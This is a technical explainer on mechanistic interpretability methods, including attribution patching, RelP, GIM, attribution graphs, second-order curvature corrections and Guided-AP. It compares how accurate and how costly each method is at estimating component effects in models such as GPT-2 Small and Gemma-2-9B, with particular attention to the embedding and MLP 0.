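RelP multiplies the modified gradient by the step, as attribution patching does with the ordinary gradient. It therefore addresses normalisation and curvature with only one backward pass. The table shows what the activation rule does for GELU, which also multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1.

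| Change in z | True change in GELU | Ordinary gradient | Frozen number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| 2 to −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −4.89 |
| −3 to 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | 0.007 |

The rule is exact for a step to zero, because the frozen number times z is the neuron's actual output. It is much less accurate for the other two steps. When a new token switches on a neuron that was off, as in the last row, the estimate has the right sign but is almost 300 times too small.

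A larger drawback of freezing attention is that a component scores zero if it affects the metric only by changing attention weights. In the earlier example, where an attention weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9 while the value fell from 1 to −1, freezing the weight gives an estimate of −0.2 for the change in their product. This has the right sign, unlike the ordinary estimate, but is only a fifth of the true size. These rules also ignore a new token embedding's effect on the queries and keys in the first layer.

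### Neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the MLP neurons that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B produces a singular or plural verb. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", kept those with the highest scores, and set the rest to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match this result, even though it used ten backward passes.

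RelP also produced more faithful circuits when the components were single entries of the MLP outputs or the residual stream. This is encouraging because Nanda's estimates were poor for the whole residual stream. But the test pooled all layers, and a method can pass it by ranking components well even if its estimates are far from the true effects.

One of their case studies involves the first layer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups. The "Dallas" group contained one neuron from layer 0, which responds mainly to Houston, and one from layer 5. Rescaling this pair's activations changed the model's top answer. The "state" group also included a layer 0 neuron, but rescaling that group left the top answer unchanged. RelP can therefore find early neurons that matter,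 at least in combination with a later one, but this example doesn't show how many it misses.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of verb choice in Pythia-1B. They used RelP to propose most of their candidate neurons, then tested the candidates by replacing their activations. Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Swapping its activations between singular and plural prompts had 83% of the effect of swapping the subject, compared with 88% for swapping the head together with every MLP neuron in the layers and positions they considered.

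Yao and colleagues did not include MLP 0 at the subject among those layers because replacing its output with an average was "globally destructive". They suggest that MLP 0 may construct the information about number, which the 18 neurons and the head then carry to the verb. This would fit its role as an extended embedding. But because their circuit excludes MLP 0, it can't be used to check RelP's scores for that layer.

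### GIM

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, corrects a bias caused by the attention softmax. Attention weights sum to one, so when one weight falls, the others rise. If several positions carry the same information, this rise makes up for the loss and the output barely changes. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it gives each of these positions a low score. GIM removes the compensating term from the backward pass.

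Zhang and Wang compared GIM with attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task. In 12 of the combinations, GIM had a significantly larger average error for the five heads with the largest true effects. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for attribution patching. A likely reason is that compensation occurs when a researcher patches a single component. The true effect includes this compensation, so an estimate that leaves it out can be too large.

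GIM did better in a separate comparison that covered heads of all sizes in Pythia-410M but not embeddings, reducing the relative error from 4.4% to 2.6%. It may improve estimates for many minor heads while making them worse for the few that matter most. Zhang and Wang also point out that GIM's developers designed it to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate the effect of one patch. Leaving out compensation could help a circuit search, which would miss redundant components if it scored them all near zero.

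### Attribution graphs

A replacement model swaps a network's nonlinear operations for linear ones that give the same outputs on one prompt. RelP uses such a model only for the backward pass. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use one to map how the network processes a prompt.

The method relies on transcoders, which researchers train to reproduce the computation of the MLPs with sparse features. For each prompt, it then freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors. Between a token embedding and the input of a feature, the remaining direct path consists only of additions and multiplications by constants. The input zⱼ of feature j is therefore

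zⱼ = Σₜ cⱼₜ · eₜ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼfᵢ + constant

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and fᵢ is the strength of an earlier feature i. The vectors cⱼₜ and the weights wᵢⱼ are fixed for this prompt. The edge from token t to feature j has weight cⱼₜ · eₜ, which is exactly the token's direct contribution in the frozen model. There is no error from curvature because nothing on the path is curved.

An attribution graph describes how the model combined the tokens it received, whereas attribution patching estimates the effect of a different token. The graph's edges do not predict that effect. Inserting a new embedding e′ into the edge formula gives a change of cⱼₜ · (e′ − eₜ), but cⱼₜ contains attention weights and normalisation factors from the original prompt. In the example above, the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the value falls from 1 to −1. The original edge is 0.1, and the frozen formula gives −0.1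 for the new token, but the token's actual contribution is −0.9. The new token would also change the strengths of earlier features, which would alter the second sum.

Arora and colleagues draw similar edges between neurons without transcoders. They isolate direct effects by stopping the gradient from passing through the MLPs between those neurons. Circuits built from these edges preserved over 80% of the model's performance on the verb task and were more faithful than circuits built from total effects or integrated gradients.

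### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the linear estimate by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a residual stream vector in GPT-2 Small, the matrix H has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, but the formula uses only its product with the step, Hδ, which is called a Hessian-vector product. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the activation gives Hδ.

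The table shows the median relative error before and after the correction, mostly for prompts that complete factual statements.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
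| MLP outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The correction removed about two thirds of the typical error for the residual stream. Zhang and Wang measured the stream at the end of each layer, so these figures leave out the embedding. The figures also pool all layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, MLP 0 is only one of 28 MLPs, so the high median there must reflect poor estimates for many later MLPs. This differs from GPT-2 Small, where Nanda found good estimates for every MLP except the first.

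Another test supports the idea that large steps cause the poor estimates in the residual stream. Zhang and Wang split the stream at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small into sparse autoencoder features and patched one feature at a time. Even without the correction, the correlation between estimated and true effects was at least 0.9996. Patching the whole stream at the same point involves the same later layers but a much larger step. Zhang and Wang did not repeat the test at the embedding or in the early layers.

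### Several steps

As described earlier, adding the second-order term more than doubled the error on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the step into K equal parts and apply the correction to each:

estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)]

where aₖ = a + kδ/K and k runs from 0 to K − 1. With five parts, the error on that task was 18.03%, lower than with no correction at all.

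Dividing the step helps in the earlier sigmoid example, where the input moves from 6 to −2 and the output changes by −0.878. A single second-order correction over the whole step gave an estimate of −0.098. Splitting the step into five parts and correcting each one gives −0.920, which is about 5% too large. The estimate improves because the curve is nearly flat at 6, but the later parts start where it is steep.

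The table compares average errors for the five most important heads. Integrated gradients uses ten points here and moves one head at a time, which takes about as much computation as the five-part correction.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One part | Five parts | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
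| Pythia-410M, factual statements | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The two Pythia rows are puzzling. When only one head changes, integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the indirect object task its error was slightly higher with 35 points (18.47%) than with ten. On factual statements, neither method removed much of the error. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang do not discuss the possibility that the estimates and the true effects came from slightly different patches. If they did, the 69% error for factual statements greatly overstates the failure of the linear approximation.

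### The cost of a curvature correction

An exact patch takes one forward pass. Correcting the estimate for a single component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the five-part version takes five times as much compute. For one component at a time, measuring the true effect with an exact patch takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

Zhang and Wang save computation by calculating Hδ for all components at once and then taking each component's share. But that share includes interactions with the other components, which do not arise when only one component changes. For example, if the metric is M = ab and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the joint calculation gives a and b a correction of 0.5 each, although changing either one alone has no effect.

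This problem does not arise if the calculation covers only one swapped token's embedding, because no other component changes. But the correction is unnecessary in that case, since the runs on the two prompts already give the true effect.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both approaches in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. In Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16. In Gemma-2-9B, the five-part correction took about 169 seconds for 256 neurons in one layer. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in that layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

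### Learning from a few exact patches

The same paper proposes Guided-AP, which patches some components exactly to learn about the errors of the others. This can work only if the errors follow a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, the errors on one set of prompts were strongly correlated with those on another, and four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so patching those four exactly on each prompt would remove most of it. The paper does not name the four, so it is unclear whether MLP 0 is among them.

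For a single prompt, Guided-AP works on one layer of MLP neurons at a time:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide the ranking into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
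4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.

The table gives results for the indirect object task in Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates only | 1.292% | 2.61 |
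| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-part correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Across three tasks in this model, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of patching only the largest estimates for the same length of time. Part of this improvement may come from reproducing a rounding error rather than correcting for curvature. Every exact measurement subtracts the metric of the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that metric would shift all the measured effects equally, and adding a common correction would reproduce the shift. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the estimates with a more precise calculation of the final logits, the improvement on indirect objects fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. On factual statements, it fell only from 26.2% to 23.4%, so rounding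 at that stage can't explain most of the gain there.

These tests covered three layers in each of three models, and the earliest was layer 9. The common correction also has to be learned from thousands of comparable neurons, and no such group exists for an embedding or the whole output of MLP 0.

A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's error from earlier prompts, which would suit MLP 0 better. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual statements, but raised it by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured mainly heads with large estimates, whose errors on those prompts may not have been typical. No one has tested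 whether the error at MLP 0 is consistent enough to correct this way.

### Patching the doubtful places directly

Nanda's John and Mary sentence has 15 tokens, including the marker for the start of the text. For a prompt of that length in GPT-2 Small, patching at every position takes 15 forward passes for the embedding, another 15 for MLP 0, and 2,160 for the 144 heads patched individually. A researcher could therefore use attribution patching for the heads, where it works well, and patch the embeddings and MLP 0 directly to get exact results. The 30 direct patches could run as a single batch.

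Many of these patches are unnecessary when the two prompts differ in one token. Only one embedding changes, and its true effect is already known. In Nanda's sentence, the altered name is the 11th of 15 tokens, so the output of MLP 0 can differ only at the last five positions, which take five forward passes to patch. Patching the residual stream at the start of layers 1 to 11 takes another 55. These 60 passes give exact effects for all the places where Nanda found poor estimates. Attribution patching for everything else takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

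Direct patching becomes less practical with smaller components or more prompts. MLP 0 has 3,072 neurons, so patching each one at five positions takes 15,360 forward passes. Judging by the times for Gemma-2-9B, this is feasible for one prompt in a model as small as GPT-2 Small, but it would be slow for thousands of prompts. A researcher could then patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, but might miss important ones that scored near zero. Patching a random sample of the remaining neurons would show how often this happens.

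An exact effect can also be uninformative. Swapping the embedding reproduces the difference in output between the two prompts, and swapping the output of MLP 0 may do nearly the same, so neither effect shows how the model uses the new token.

Patching edges is more informative, because it shows which later components use the embedding or MLP 0's output. If we patch all positions together, GPT-2 Small has 445 edges from the embeddings: three for each of the 144 heads (query, key and value), one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the output. Another 408 edges leave MLP 0. Patching all 853 exactly would take 853 forward passes and cover 2.6% of the model's 32,491 edges. We could use attribution patching for the rest. The 853 include the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0, which attribution with a single gradient missed when Hanna and colleagues looked for a subject–verb agreement circuit.
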